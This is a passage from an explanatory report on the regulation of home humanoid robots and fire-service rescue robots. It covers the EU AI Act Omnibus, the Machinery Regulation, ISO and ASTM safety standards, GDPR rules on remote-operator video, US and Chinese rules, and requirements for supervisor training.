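Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act, including Article 14, also no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of machinery law. The law firm Cooley explains that manufacturers could otherwise have faced two sets of duties for the same safety component. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, a rescue robot may have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on supervisory functions, but no equivalent of Article 14's clause on automation bias.

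The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". AI used solely for convenience, automation or user assistance does not count if it has no bearing on safety, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. A language model that plans a robot's chores could meet the definition, because it could tell the robot to put a metal bowl in the microwave. It could still not be high-risk if the law does not require an outside assessment.

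Where the AI Act applies directly, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Robots that learn from interventions may receive a new control policy every few weeks, so companies and regulators will have to decide which updates are significant. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, such as a fire service, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

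### Safety standards and test methods

Laws like these set general goals, and technical standards give engineers more specific guidance. Most standards are voluntary, but in the EU a manufacturer that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The main standard for home robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. The 2014 edition covered personal care robots. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the market has since split into many types of robot, each with its own hazards. The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026. It also covers professional and commercial service robots and deals with physical contact between robots and people, but excludes industrial and medical uses. According to iTeh Standards'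 *Robotics*, a 2024 draft also set no requirements for robots that carry people or take part in road traffic.

ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists the Machinery Regulation as related to the revised standard. But a presumption of conformity depends on the standard being cited in the Official Journal, so the listing alone does not create one.

ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), for robots that must balance. BSI notes that earlier standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not address the hazards of these robots. In mid-2026 the new standard was still a committee draft, an earlier stage than the revision of ISO 13482. It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that restrict public access.

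The draft therefore leaves out home humanoids and cites ISO 13482 as an example of a standard for them. It also leaves out hazards from underground use, explosive or corrosive surroundings and nuclear sites, which are among the places where rescuers most need robots. Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, similarly found that key safety standards had not kept up with the technology.

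Standards for rescue robots instead measure what the robots can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with emergency responders and manufacturers to develop a series of tests, which the standards organisation ASTM International publishes. The abilities tested include climbing stairs, seeing fine detail, keeping radio contact and searching a maze.

In one of them, ASTM E2828, the robot crosses a "stepfield", a floor of square wooden posts cut to different heights to imitate rubble. The operator drives it repeatedly along a set path from a station where they cannot see or hear it directly. Evaluators record how many repetitions it completes and how long they take. Repetition matters because a single success is weak evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds only 80% of the time still has about an 11% chance of completing ten repetitions without a failure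 (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

The test has no general pass mark, so each fire service decides what result it needs. It measures the robot and its operator together, so NIST has been able to compare trainees' scores with those of expert operators on the same course. A fire service can use this comparison to judge whether someone is ready to operate a robot. Driving scores would be less useful for judging whether someone can supervise several autonomous robots and notice when one goes wrong.

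### A remote operator's video under data-protection law

The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force. Under the GDPR, video of an identifiable person is personal data, and transmitting or viewing it counts as processing. The regulation therefore covers a remote operator's live video even if nobody records it. The GDPR exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes, but not the companies that provide the means of processing.

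A company needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses video. Its contract with the owner may justify recording the video a robot needs to wash the dishes, but guests have not signed it, so the company would need their consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs their interests and rights. It would also have to tell them who is collecting the video and why. Images that reveal someone's health, such as a person being helped to dress, may need an additional justification.

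Training is a separate purpose. If a company cleaned homes only for customers who consented to training, it would struggle to show that they had consented freely. It could try to rely on legitimate interest instead, but customers and guests could then object. The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Tau keeps video indefinitely unless a customer asks for its deletion, which would be hard to defend in Europe.

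A company must also make the most protective settings the default and assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. If an operator outside Europe views the video, the rules on international transfers may also apply.

Rescuers have a simpler justification for processing personal data, because they can do it to protect someone's life or carry out a public task without asking an unconscious person for consent. A robotics company would need a further justification to train on the footage afterwards, and could often reduce the intrusion by removing the parts that show victims.

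### The United States and China

As of late 2026, the United States appears to have no federal law specifically for home humanoids or ground rescue robots. Companies can generally sell a home robot without government approval, but they must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Employers must protect workers, including fire crews and people who operate robots remotely, from recognised serious hazards. The American standard for industrial robots, R15.06, does not apply to homes. OEM Magazine reported that it was due for an update to match new international rules.

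Privacy protection depends largely on state law and on companies keeping their promises. California's main privacy law applies only to businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as having annual revenue of more than about $25 million or trading data on 100,000 people or households. A startup as small as Tau may well fall below them.

Federal regulators can still act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting employees and contractors view customers' private videos and of using videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete certain videos along with the models and algorithms derived from them. The case matters for home robots because deleting a recording may not be enough if a company has already trained a model on it.

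China has gone further in writing rules for humanoids as such. Its first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. They are voluntary, according to *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (RFID世界网, 2026). *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (北京日报, 2026) describes some of the figures in them:

- The recommended top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second.
- The robot should update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second.
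- One arm should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp rigid objects, and 85% for soft or fragile ones.

The speed limit would make remote supervision safer. If the operator's delay is one second, a robot moving at the limit stops in about a third of the distance it would need at NEO's listed walking speed. The minimum grasping success rate is modest. A robot that met it exactly and did not retry would pick up 14 toys without a failure only about 23% of the time.

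China may adopt binding rules for humanoid robots. In August 2026 the government proposed developing at least 100 key standards for them by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December, the industry ministry published plans for nine mandatory standards in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (工业和信息化部, 2026) and gave the public until 9 December to comment. Companies do not yet have to meet these standards, because both documents only propose developing them.

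One proposed standard would cover ethics. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (新华网, 2026) lists informed consent, automatic protection in private situations, timed deletion of data and a permanent identification code for each robot. The robot would also have to keep reminding people that it is a robot. When a robot is under remote control, it is at least as important for people to know that a human is watching, but the published outline does not mention this.

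### The rules applied to both robots

| | Home humanoid | Fire service's ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Unclear if sold as a household appliance; probably applies if a cleaning company uses it | Applies |
| High-risk AI in the EU | If machine learning performs certain safety functions, or the robot recognises emotions | If machine learning performs certain safety functions, or software sets priorities for sending rescuers |
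| Main standards | ISO 13482 | NIST and ASTM performance tests |
| Basis for video in the EU | Contract, consent or legitimate interest | Protecting life or a public task |
| United States | General product safety and consumer law | Workplace safety law and the buyer's own requirements |
| China | Voluntary standards from April 2027; mandatory ones planned | The same, but only if it is a humanoid |

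### How attentive and well trained a supervisor must be

None of these EU rules sets a maximum response time, limits the number of robots per person or requires supervisors to pass a test. The Machinery Regulation requires an alert when a robot needs help, but in the earlier queueing example with twelve robots, every robot could have sent that alert and still waited 12 minutes on average.

The Omnibus may have weakened the rules on training. The Commission has to carry over the requirements of Article 14 of the AI Act into machinery law, but not those of Article 26, which requires overseers to be competent and trained. Companies also have a more general duty to promote their staff's understanding of AI, but the Act now specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level.

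The rules for tests are stricter. The Omnibus lets EU countries permit real-world tests of AI-enabled machinery, but the people overseeing them must be suitably qualified and have the necessary training and authority. The same robot could therefore have a better-qualified supervisor during testing than after it goes on sale. Employers still have to train workers who use equipment, and EU countries can add their own requirements for using machinery safely.

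Aviation law shows that more specific rules are possible. Under the usual American rules for small commercial drones, a pilot must pass a knowledge test, keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time, unless the authorities grant an exception. A one-robot limit would be too strict for ground robots that can safely wait for help, and too lenient for a humanoid carrying hot oil near a child. Regulators could instead stage faults while supervisors watch as many robots as they would on the job, and measure how many faults the supervisors notice and how quickly they respond.

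Such a test would suit rescue workers and remote operators, but few buyers would accept an exam before using a household robot. The manufacturer has to assume that the owner is untrained and often not watching the robot. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They allow a court to reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a judge may be the first to decide how closely an owner should have been watching.
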